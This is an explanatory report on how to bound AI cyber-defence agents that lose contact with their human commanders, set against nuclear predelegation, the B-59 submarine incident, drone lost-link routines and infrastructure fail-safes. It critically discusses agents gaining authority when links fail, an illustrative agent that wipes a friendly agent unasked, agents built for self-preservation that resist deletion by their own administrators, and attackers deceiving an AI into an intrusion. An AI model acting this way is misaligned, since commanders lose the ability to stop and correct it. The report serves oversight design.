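# Human Override and Bounded Delegation for AI Agents in Interrupted Military Cyber Operations

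## Cyber operations, AI agents and the ways contact is lost

Armed forces have started to use AI agents in cyber operations. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, without a human directing each step. The people responsible for an agent monitor and instruct it over a communications link. In wartime, they can lose contact with it because an enemy jams the link, equipment breaks or a commander orders radio silence. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide beforehand what it may do alone, and how people will stop or redirect it when they can't reach it over the usual link.

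In a hypothetical case, a defensive agent runs on the servers of a remote base that reaches its headquarters through a single satellite link. One night the agent detects an intruder moving from a maintenance laptop towards the server that schedules fuel and aircraft, and it asks headquarters for permission to isolate that server. The link drops before an answer arrives, and nobody awake on the base is trained to take over. The agent can isolate the server, which would probably stop the intruder and certainly stop the scheduling, or it can wait. It cannot find out whether headquarters approved the request, refused it or never received it.

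That base is invented. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018), a design study by a NATO research group, describes a similar case second by second. An agent called Blue-17 guards one device on a battlefield network. It detects suspicious activity after 0.2 seconds and messages its command node almost at once. At three seconds it has received no reply, so it asks two neighbouring agents. It has still heard nothing at ten seconds, and at twelve it blocks or diverts the malware's traffic on its own. At 23 seconds one neighbour replies, but the reply's digital signature fails the check. Blue-17 concludes that this neighbour may be compromised, quarantines or destroys the neighbouring agent at 28 seconds, and puts a copy of itself on that agent's device. The timings are illustrative, and no human takes part.

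*Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) described agents of this sort when they were beyond the AI of the day. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026) reports that by August 2026 US Army Cyber Command had 17 "agentic" elements searching the military's network daily, with humans still responsible for every risk.

### Agents, operations, command and control

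Kott and colleagues use "agent" for any software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to achieve its goals. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the word has more recently come to mean systems built on large language models. The difference matters for setting limits. Most research agents for network defence learned by trial and error in simulations and choose from a fixed menu of actions, which limits what they can do. An agent built on a language model can write new code, and it takes in orders and ordinary data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

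A cyber operation is action taken through computer networks to defend one's own systems, or to spy on, disrupt or damage another's. *JP 3-12*, the US Department of Defense's doctrine for such operations in its public 2018 edition, distinguishes three kinds that matter here. Internal defensive measures, such as isolating the scheduling server, happen inside the network that the force is defending. Response actions are also defensive, but they reach into systems outside that network without the owners' permission. For example, the agent might act against the foreign server from which the intruder takes instructions. Offensive operations project power through foreign networks for purposes other than stopping an attack in progress or about to begin.

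A standing order covers internal defence of the department's own network. Response actions and offensive operations need a specific military order, with attention to scope and to the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, against what and how a force may act. DOD classifies a mission by the intent of whoever ordered it, whatever techniques it uses, so the same technical step can belong to a response action or to an offensive operation. An agent out of contact can't work out what it is allowed to do from what its tools can do, so someone must tell it before contact is lost.

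When a link fails, a commander loses control of an AI agent but keeps command of it. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by rank or assignment. It defines control as the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission, which consists of direction, feedback, information and communication. All four run over the satellite link, so when the link drops, the commander can neither see nor change what the agent does. The commander still holds authority over the agent and is still accountable for its actions, since under Army doctrine delegation "does not absolve commanders of their responsibility".

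Delegation is the usual remedy. Bounded delegation means authority given in advance to act without further approval, within stated limits of purpose, target, effect and time. For example, the base commander might let the agent isolate any server except those that run the clinic and the control tower, for up to six hours.

Human override is the power of an authorised person to stop, correct or replace what the agent is doing, soon enough to make a difference. The timing is the demanding part of this definition. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, argues that if a system finishes an action before any human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority, however many people were nominally supervising it.

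Some doubt that fast intervention is worth having. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, compares the agent to a self-driving car when a pedestrian suddenly appears in front of it. A passenger who has hardly driven since buying the car will probably do worse than the software if they grab the wheel, and cyber defence is less suited to human reflexes than driving is. Kott would instead have supervisors carefully adjust the agent's goals and constraints while it runs. This is a decent argument against overriding individual countermeasures, but a weaker one against having the power to halt an agent that is dismantling the wrong machine. Changing an agent's goals also requires a working link, just as stopping it does.

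### The kinds of interruption

An interruption is any period in which the responsible humans cannot reliably observe or instruct the agent. The cause affects what information the humans and the agent each have, so a sensible rule for one cause can be a bad one for another.

When a link is cut, both sides can at least find out that they have lost contact. They usually rely on a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the link works, and each side treats contact as lost after several missed beats in a row. Headquarters then has the agent's last report and the orders it was working under, but doesn't know what it has done since. The agent has detailed, current information about its own machines, but its information about everything else is increasingly out of date, so it might not know that a ceasefire has begun. Neither can tell from silence alone whether the cause is jamming, a broken antenna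 or a destroyed headquarters. The link may also fail in only one direction. In the NATO timeline, the neighbouring agents received Blue-17's message and knew it was in trouble, but Blue-17 had no sign that anyone had heard.

A degraded link still carries messages, but they arrive late or in pieces. Headquarters sees the network as it was some time ago and may approve an action for a situation that has already passed. The agent may get an order without being able to tell whether the sender had read the agent's latest report. Timestamps show how old a message is, but they don't help when the agent had to choose within half a minute and the order arrived later.

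A forged link is the worst case because contact may appear intact at both ends. Kott warns that sophisticated malware may begin by degrading or spoofing the communications of any system that relies on a remote monitoring centre. Headquarters can see a healthy network while the agent receives well-formed orders that no commander wrote. A heartbeat signal does not protect against this if the enemy can imitate it.

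Digital signatures let an agent reject a forged message, but a failed check does not prove forgery, because jamming can garble a genuine message so that it fails too. Blue-17 treated one bad signature as grounds to wipe a friendly agent, and did so five seconds later without asking anyone. Deception can also arrive by routes other than the command link. In the intrusion campaign against roughly thirty organisations disclosed in November 2025, the attackers tricked an AI model into treating the operation as an authorised defensive exercise, as Oktenli recounts for the Modern War Institute. An agent misled in this way may not contact headquarters even when its link is working.

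Sometimes the link works but the operator is absent or overwhelmed. Heartbeats arrive and the agent's requests reach a screen, but nobody reads them. The agent can confirm that a request was delivered but not that anyone paid attention to it, and a careless designer may let it count silence as consent. An overwhelmed operator has all the information but no time to find the part that matters. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the US Army presented a version of this problem to 14 companies at the Pentagon, in which an adversary launches thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once and the defenders have to respond. A human who must approve each countermeasure in that scenario is out of contact for most practical purposes. Kott and colleagues want agents to filter their alerts down to the few that affect the mission, which helps but lets the agent choose what its supervisor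 sees.

Radio silence, unlike all of these, is deliberate. A force stops transmitting so that the enemy can't find it. If the commander ordered the silence, headquarters expects to hear nothing and may know when it will end. The agent can sometimes still listen, and it could report, but doing so would give away its position. An agent may also be allowed to choose silence for itself. Kott and colleagues want theirs to hide from enemy malware and to stop communicating with other agents where the enemy might be watching. People at headquarters then can't tell whether a silent agent is hiding, has failed or has stopped sending requests. Kott and colleagues also warn against an agent learning from experience that requests to its command node are "generally fruitless".

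The last kind arises because many current agents run in two places. A local program holds the tools, passwords and task list, while the language model that does the planning runs in a data centre elsewhere. The agent loses the model if the link between them breaks. It can also lose the model while every military link is working, if the provider has an outage or ends the service. Kott thought in 2018 that the enemy's inevitable interference ruled out relying on distant computers in battle. The humans may know exactly what has happened and be able to contact everyone they need to, but have no connection to the model. The program left on the base still has live credentials and half-finished tasks. It has either no means of reasoning about them or a smaller backup model that may behave differently from the one its operators tested.

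An agent that sends a request and gets no reply may be unable to tell whether the link has been cut, the operator is absent or the headquarters has been disabled. A rule that requires one action when the agent is jammed and another when it is ignored therefore depends on a distinction the agent often can't make, and an enemy has every reason to make it harder.

### Why drone practice does not carry over

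Military drones also lose their links, and the standard responses are to fly a preset route, circle or return to base. These responses are hard to apply to software agents. The drones that Kott described in 2018 were largely tele-operated and followed predefined waypoints, with humans deciding the details, so a plan for a lost link only had to supply the next waypoints. A software agent in the middle of an intrusion has no equivalent of returning to base, and if it halts halfway through reconfiguring a network, it leaves the network partly reconfigured.

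Code can also copy itself. Kott and colleagues want their agent to be able to spread to another friendly device, but only in exceptional and well-specified conditions of military necessity. They reject the comparison with a virus on that ground, so their defence depends on those conditions being met. They acknowledge the risk, citing the Morris worm and Stuxnet, two programs that spread beyond their intended networks. They suggest that several devices should have to agree before an agent moves, and that an agent should delete itself if it finds itself out of bounds, but they add that these controls need more research. Copying makes an agent harder to recall, because a stop order has to reach every copy.

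A drone's flight ends when its fuel runs out, whatever its software does. A software agent on a server has mains power and can run for months. Agents on vehicles or handheld devices have limited power and processing, so they differ less from drones, but a battery limits them less reliably than fuel limits a drone, since someone may recharge it. An authority lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless a human renews it, is an attempt to impose a similar limit on software agents.

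A cyber agent is harder to confine than a drone, whose crew can draw a boundary on a map, because networks overlap. Kott expected an army brigade's devices to interact, willingly or not, with those of the surrounding population, at densities of perhaps a million devices per square kilometre in a large city. DOD itself relies on private and partner networks whose security it cannot guarantee. An agent following an intruder may therefore enter the network of a hospital or an allied ministry, and while its link is down no operator can alert it to the mistake.

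The stop order may also have to travel through a network that the enemy controls. An enemy can jam or spoof a drone's link but doesn't normally have access to the aircraft's own computers, whereas a defensive cyber agent works on systems the enemy has already broken into. Kott treats malware disabling or spoofing the platform's communications as the general case. Designers respond by making the agent stealthy, persistent and hard to remove, and Kott and colleagues list self-preservation among its concerns. Unless its designers take care, the agent will also resist deletion by an administrator on its own side whose credentials it can no longer verify.

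### The central difficulty

Nobody can recall an agent that always continues when it loses contact, but making it always stop would let an enemy disable it by cutting its link.

The enemy who broke into the base's network may well be the one jamming its satellite link, and would time the jamming for when the agent was about to act. A rule that the agent always stops when it loses contact could let that enemy stop it by jamming the link. But an agent that always continues would keep pursuing a mistaken target or carrying out an order since withdrawn, and would keep acting even if someone had already deceived it.

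The U.S. Army tells soldiers who cannot reach their commander to act, provided they stay within the commander's intent, while Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants a high-stakes action to abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. The two positions partly agree, because Oktenli would let a system continue alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, meaning that people can undo its effects completely and soon. Isolating a computer is the standard example, but even its effects can't always be undone. On the remote base, someone can reconnect the scheduling server in the morning, but that won't undo the delay if a medical flight failed to leave overnight because the schedule was down.

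## How armed forces delegate authority to units out of contact

Ships, patrols and missile crews lost contact with headquarters long before software agents existed, and armed forces have handled this in very different ways, mostly because some mistakes would be much worse than others. An army expects an infantry officer who is out of contact to carry on, while the United States builds its nuclear weapons so that a crew out of contact cannot fire them.

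### Mission command and weapons control status

Under mission command, commanders give subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and let them choose how to carry it out. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Prussian army about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, though its members apply it quite differently.

General Martin Dempsey, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out an American version in a 2012 white paper included in *Selected Works*. He expected future forces to act promptly and coherently "with minimum communications", and thought that officers who routinely passed decisions up the chain would surrender the initiative to the enemy. In the paper, such delegation depends on understanding, intent and trust. Subordinates must understand their situation well enough to foresee the indirect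 effects of their actions. They must also know the commander's intent, meaning the operation's purpose and intended end state. The commander must trust them, "but not blindly", giving them missions within their abilities and supervising some more closely than others. Officers learn this over years of training in confusing situations, and Dempsey wanted commanders to treat an honest mistake made within the intent as part of that learning.

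Mission command is attractive for units that expect jamming because subordinates already have permission to act, so losing contact changes little. In a footnote, Dempsey too quickly equates mission command with "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. The two are close while the link works, but when it fails, the superior can't object, so a subordinate under command by negation is no longer subject to a veto.

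Air defence units use a much narrower form of delegation. Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, in a column for The Blaze, describes three weapons control statuses a commander can set. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. The commander chooses according to the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and may set different statuses for different units at the same time.

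An air defense battery that loses its link still has a weapons control status, which its crew can follow without interpreting anyone's purpose. But the crew can't learn whether the status still suits the situation. If the crew can't identify an aircraft, it holds fire under "tight" and may shoot under "free". No status protects against a wrong identification, which led American Patriot batteries to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

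Thibeau wants the Pentagon to apply the same three settings to autonomous weapons, which its Directive 3000.09 doesn't do. Thibeau would allow the permissive settings only where it is easy to tell friend from enemy, such as a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian shipping. It is rarely that easy on computer networks. Most of the machines an agent encounters there belong to unknown parties, so an agent set to "free" would have permission to act against nearly all of them.

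### Nuclear predelegation

In predelegation, a superior gives a subordinate authority in advance, to use if the subordinate can't reach the superior. President Dwight Eisenhower predelegated the use of nuclear weapons, first in the mid-1950s for the air defence of US territory and then more broadly in an authorisation he signed in May 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the 23 pages of instructions that put the 1957 authorisation into effect, though the government still withholds parts of them.

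The authority went to a few very senior officers, among them the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower wanted only six or seven people to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. He said giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". The National Security Archive, the research group that won the documents' release, says there was particular concern that these officers should not pass the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without the President's specific approval.

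The instructions described the kinds of attack that could justify nuclear use, so that nobody would answer a border skirmish with a nuclear weapon. They covered a submarine missile attack on the United States, air or missile attacks on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The President and the Bomb's *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)* summarises an earlier draft from February 1957. That draft would have limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report to the President immediately.

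Losing contact, for example through a broken antenna, would not by itself have given a commander additional authority. In the declassified part of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the relevant passage begins with two conditions. A nuclear attack on the United States must in fact have occurred, as authenticated by procedures the President had approved, and communication with the Joint Chiefs must be impossible.

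The authority was also "effective only until it is possible" to reach the President or whoever was lawfully acting in the President's place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* adds an instruction for the commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. A recall could undo a decision already under way if the weapon was a bomber, but not if it was a ballistic missile that had already been launched.

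Burr describes Eisenhower tightening the wording of drafts over two years so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He evidently didn't think careful drafting was enough, because in November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text.

Apart from a reference to missiles, however, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started using nuclear weapons on his own authority. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, the files suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement, and unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still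 existed.

### Codes from above, and letters from the dead

Governments use predelegation to make sure nuclear weapons work when needed, and locks to keep them from working when they aren't wanted. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, insiders call this combined demand the "always/never rule", meaning that the weapons must always work when the President orders it and never detonate otherwise.

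A permissive action link is a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without entering the right code. American missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside before they can use their weapons. A switch inside a modern warhead isolates the firing system until it receives a unique signal of human intent. Designers are not allowed to store that signal in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The two-person rule requires at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

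These locks keep the weapon inert unless the crew receives a code, whatever the crew believes about the war. The drawback is that an enemy who destroys everyone able to send the code also prevents retaliation. The Joint Chiefs once argued that no single device could be expected to improve both safety and readiness, and the United States didn't finish replacing its older mechanical locks until 1987. An article in War on the Rocks about limited nuclear strikes similarly argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons.

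The two methods also interfere with each other. A commander who has predelegated authority but no code cannot exercise that authority. Whoever delegates it must therefore also hand over the code or store it where the commander can get it, after which the lock no longer restrains that commander.

Britain leaves the decision about nuclear retaliation on board its submarines. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, and the crews keep them in a safe inside another safe. Forces News lists the four instructions that, as far as outsiders know, a letter can contain: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. But *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* reports that the Ministry of Defence, in answer to a freedom of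 information request, said it held no record of the options.

According to Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026), a crew opens the prime minister's letter only after concluding that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. If that never happens, the letter is destroyed unread when the next prime minister takes office. The scheme works only if the crew can fire without a new code from London. In exchange for that risk, Britain gets a decision its elected leader made in advance and in calm conditions, though without knowing anything about the war in which a captain might read it.

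The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for the same emergency. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ on how much of it was automatic. In the usual account, it entered service in 1985, and the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles as they flew across the country. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

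### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying 21 conventional torpedoes and one nuclear torpedo. In the USSR Northern Fleet Headquarters' report *About participation of submarines* (1962), Soviet staff officers complained that American jamming delayed Moscow's orders for hours, and sometimes for a whole day. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was aboard B-59, recalled in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* that the crews followed the missile crisis through snatches of American public radio.

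The US Navy wanted to bring the submarines to the surface without a fight. Its ships dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to signal them to come up. On 24 October, Washington sent Moscow a notice explaining the signal, but the captains have since said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, said in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the effect inside the hull was like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The compartments were at 45 to 50 degrees Celsius, carbon dioxide was building up and men on duty were fainting. On the evening of 27 October, with its batteries almost flat, B-59 surfaced among American warships.

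The evidence for these events is good. American deck logs record the depth charges and the surfacing, and within weeks the Northern Fleet's officers had described the armament, the heat and the delayed orders. The dispute is about whether the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the nuclear torpedo to be made ready.

Orlov said that B-59's captain, Savitsky, ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared while the submarine was still submerged. Savitsky was exhausted and could not reach the General Staff. He summoned the officer responsible for the torpedo and told him to prepare it, shouting "Maybe the war has already started up there". He then talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that the other submarine captains did not believe Savitsky would have given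 such an order.

One of those captains, Ryurik Ketov, later told a version set on the surface, which the National Security Archive (2022) published from a 2012 interview. In his account, American aircraft flew low over B-59 with searchlights on and cannon firing, and Savitsky, on the conning tower, believed he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

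The Archive thinks that Savitsky did give the order, and two more officers from B-59 support this. But neither they nor Orlov saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov was on a different submarine. Arkhipov did see it, but he avoids the subject in his one known public account, from 1997. He describes a captain too dazzled to give any orders, and mentions an instinctive dive only as something that could have happened. The Northern Fleet's report doesn't mention a torpedo order either, but this proves little because the captains tried for almost forty years to keep the incident quiet.

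The best-known version of the story has the least support. In it, three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, and only Arkhipov voted no. Wikipedia's *Soviet submarine B-59* repeats the three-officer rule with a "citation needed" tag. Orlov described a consultation but no vote.

It isn't clear what the captains were allowed to do. Arkhipov quoted a written order that permitted conventional weapons on the naval commander-in-chief's order or in case of armed attack. The National Security Archive reports spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. Burr and Blanton repeat an account in which the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo on a sister submarine, B-130, told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. These instructions may have been parts of one coherent policy, but the men on board would have had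 trouble recognizing it.

In both versions, Savitsky heard nothing from Moscow, heard or saw explosions close by, and wrongly concluded that war had begun. In Ketov's account, a blocked stairway and a colleague with a better view stopped him from acting on that conclusion. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to contemplate using nuclear torpedoes more than once. A captain authorized to fire whenever he was both cut off and under attack could have believed in good faith that he met both conditions on 27 October, even though the silence was due to jamming and the explosions were a signal.

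### Drones that lose their link

Drone operators plan for lost contact on almost every flight. If the aircraft receives no valid signal for a set period, its software starts a routine that the crew loaded before take-off and may update in flight. Typically the drone climbs to improve reception, flies to a chosen point and circles there while it tries to reconnect. If that fails, it returns to base or lands at a designated place. Air traffic controllers who know the routine can keep other aircraft clear.

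On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from an airfield in southern Maryland. It should have turned back by itself, but the Navy said a software fault kept it from following its preprogrammed return procedure. It flew some 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Its operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and brought it back.

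Nobody was hurt. This was a relatively easy lost-link problem because the helicopter had a single known destination and no enemy, and its designers had a clear idea of safe behaviour. But the return procedure, like any software, had faults, and they appeared when nobody could correct them. The operators recovered the aircraft because they had a second way to reach it. If all their control had run through the first station, they would have been relying on the routine that had just failed.

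### What varies between the arrangements

| Arrangement | What the unit may do in silence | Who decides on the spot | When the authority ends | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission command | Anything within the commander's intent | The subordinate | New orders, or the end of the mission | The subordinate's own judgement |
| Weapons control status | Fire at targets the status permits | The unit's crew | A commander changes the status | None about the link |
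| Eisenhower's predelegation | Use nuclear weapons after listed kinds of attack | A very senior commander | Contact with the President returns | A qualifying attack, and failed communications |
| US nuclear codes | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable | Silence never counts |
| Letters of last resort | Follow the prime minister's letter | The submarine's crew | The next prime minister takes office | An attack on Britain, and no orders coming |
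| Drone lost-link routine | Fly a preset route | Nobody | The link returns, or the drone lands | A set time without a signal |

The more harm a unit can do, the more evidence its superiors generally demand before it acts alone. A timer is enough for a drone that loses contact, because a false alarm only wastes some fuel while the drone circles. Eisenhower and the British both wanted evidence of an attack beyond the loss of contact itself. An AI agent could follow the same scale, with a timer triggering its mildest actions and much stronger evidence required for the rest.

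Copying the strict end of the scale is a problem for a cyber agent because the agent gets its evidence of an attack from logs and sensors on machines that the intruder may already control. Eisenhower's commanders, by contrast, had a procedure for authenticating an attack, and nuclear explosions are hard to fake. An enemy who knew that the agent gained extra powers when it was both cut off and under attack could try to arrange both conditions.

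Requiring several people to agree is also hard to reproduce in software. The two-person rule works because each person can notice the other's mistake. Two copies of one model, given the same forged log, will probably make the same mistake. Kott and colleagues suggest that several devices should agree before an agent moves to a new machine. This would help against a single compromised device, but much less against a fault that all the agents share. A better check would be a second person on the base or, failing that, a simple program built separately from the agent.

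The authority Eisenhower delegated ended when contact returned, and a drone's authority ends the same way. This is sensible if contact will return and the unit can recognise a genuine message. For an agent that may run for months on a server, or whose enemy can forge the message, the return of contact is a poor way to end its authority unless there is also a time limit.

### Human and machine subordinates

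Most of these arrangements assume that the authority is delegated to a person. The few top commanders who held Eisenhower's instructions, like the submarine captain with the letter, had long military careers behind them and could fill gaps in the text with what they knew their superiors would want. They also had legal duties of their own. A soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order and can go to prison for obeying one. None of this is true of a software agent, which has no career or liberty to lose, though it may decline an instruction because of how its developers trained it.

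Trust also works differently with agents. Dempsey says commanders should learn what each subordinate can do and adjust their supervision to match. A commander can learn an agent's habits in exercises in a similar way, but an update to the underlying model may suddenly change those habits, even though the agent keeps the same name and place in the unit.

Agents have some advantages over people. Savitsky was exhausted, overheated and furious, and an agent would have been none of these. An agent can also follow a numerical limit more consistently than any frightened crew could. But the people around Savitsky could see something was wrong and talk to him, while an agent running alone on a server may have nobody nearby to do the same.

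Hepworth and colleagues think mission command can be extended to machines. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine acts by itself within them. The designers try to shape the machine's constraints and preferences to resemble the legal, ethical and military considerations that bear on the commander, rather than trying to predict every action. The usual standard in debates about autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues define as a person's direct oversight of a system and ability to intervene in it. They object that such control needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and that it slows the machine to human speed.

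Drawing on earlier work by Bunker, they rate each principle of mission command by whether it applies to machines. They answer yes for risk acceptance and competence, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and disciplined initiative. They answer no for mutual trust because, in their view, a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it.

Hepworth and colleagues' main illustration is a fictional battlefield rescue. A commander sends a wounded, unconscious soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle, telling it to put concealment before speed and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it relaxes the limit on its own and takes the detour. The commander learns of this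 partway through the journey and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, just as it would between people.

The vehicle gained authority by losing contact. It had to consult the commander about a 7% detour while the link worked, but not after the link failed. The example is sympathetic because the detour was small and the harm from waiting was obvious, but an enemy who noticed this could loosen the vehicle's limits by jamming the link. The commander's approval doesn't solve the problem, because it came when the vehicle was already on the new route, and a refusal might have come too late. The same reasoning would let the agent on the remote base isolate a server it had been told to ask about, on the ground that nobody answered.

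Hepworth and colleagues would place accountability for the results of an agent's actions in the military unit as a whole, through its doctrine and team controls. An American officer writing in War on the Rocks wants agents to carry out a commander's intent even when cut off, but concedes that giving an agent a subordinate's position does not make it answerable as a person would be. The officer concludes that commanders must own every authority and every risk. This position is more convincing because a unit can't discipline its software, and it gives commanders a strong reason to set the agents' limits themselves.

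An older version of the idea avoids the rescue vehicle's problem. Hepworth and colleagues recount that Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for directives written in advance, modelled on those patients write about their medical care, that state which bounded actions a system may take in which circumstances. A rescue order written this way could have allowed a detour of up to 10% if the vehicle couldn't contact anyone. The vehicle would have taken the same road, but under a decision the commander had made before it left.

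## How infrastructure operators plan for lost contact

Railways, airlines, power companies and chemical plants also decide in advance what happens when communication fails, often for machinery that can't interpret instructions. A valve can't act within the commander's intent, so someone has to decide whether it should open, close or stay where it is.

### Fail-safe, hold-last-state and manual control

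Equipment is fail-safe if losing its signal or power puts it into a state its designers consider safe, without anyone's help. Train air brakes are the classic example. Air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure falls and the brakes come on, without any device having to detect the fault or report it.

Equipment that holds its last state keeps doing what it was doing when the signal was lost. For example, a pump running at 70% of full speed stays at 70%. This suits short interruptions to a steady process, but it gets riskier as the interruption goes on, because conditions drift away from those the operator chose that speed for.

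Under local manual control, a person on site works the equipment directly, such as by turning a valve or closing a switch. That person can notice things a remote operator can't, such as a smell of burning. This works only if someone nearby still knows how to do the job and the equipment can be moved by hand.

The right choice depends on the process. A train can nearly always stop, though a burning train shouldn't stop in a tunnel. An aircraft in cloud can't stop at all. A nuclear reactor still gives off about 6% of its full heat just after it shuts down, so its cooling has to continue. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed, but they melted down because the tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling.

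A single furnace can need valves that fail in opposite positions. When the signal is lost, one spring closes the fuel valve and another opens the cooling-water valve. Whether a valve's failure position is safe depends on what flows through it. Similarly, whether an AI agent can safely halt depends on what it was in the middle of doing and what else relies on it.

### Pilots who lose their radio

Aviation has the most detailed rule for people who must carry on without instructions. eCFR's *IFR operations*, the online text of US regulation 14 CFR 91.185, covers pilots who lose two-way radio contact under instrument flight rules. Under these rules, pilots can fly through cloud using their instruments, and ground controllers keep the aircraft apart.

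A pilot who can see well enough to fly visually, either immediately or after coming out of cloud, must do so and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot has to work out the route, the altitude and when to start descending.

The pilot flies the route that controllers last assigned. If a controller was steering the aircraft by giving it headings, the pilot flies directly to the point the controller had named. A pilot with no assigned route follows the one controllers said to expect or, if they gave none, the one in the flight plan.

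A pilot who loses radio contact flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that stretch of the route, and any that controllers said to expect. If a controller assigns 5,000 feet and the radio then fails, the pilot climbs to 8,000 feet on reaching mountains where that is the minimum, and returns to 5,000 after passing them.

Timing depends on the clearance limit, the point to which controllers have so far allowed the aircraft to fly. If an approach to the airport begins there, the pilot starts down as close as possible to the time controllers said to expect further clearance or, if they gave no time, to the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. If no approach begins there, the pilot leaves the clearance limit at the time controllers gave, or immediately on arrival if they gave none. The pilot then flies to a point where an approach does begin and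 starts down as close as possible to the calculated arrival time.

When the radio fails, the pilot follows a rule that relies almost entirely on what a controller said earlier and what the pilot filed before take-off. Controllers have the same information and, according to the FAA's *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, provide their service on the assumption that the pilot is following the rule. They can therefore move other aircraft out of the pilot's way. The pilot can also set the transponder, which answers radar signals, to a code that means the radio has failed.

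The FAA lets the pilot decide whether the failure is an emergency, and in an emergency the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary. This power is reasonable for a licensed human who will be on board for the consequences. Giving it to a cyber agent would be dangerous, because an agent that could declare its own emergency could release itself from its limits, much as the rescue vehicle did in Hepworth and colleagues' story.

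The aviation rule is also public and assumes that nobody is trying to exploit it. The ability to predict what a silent agent is doing would help headquarters, but it would also help an enemy who learned the agent's instructions.

### Control centres and the 2003 blackout

Electricity grid equipment keeps running when the people supervising it lose their view of it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the continent's grid standards, addresses this problem in standard EOP-008. WECC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* is the version that took effect in British Columbia in October 2020. It applies to the organisations that operate transmission lines, balance supply with demand, and coordinate whole regions.

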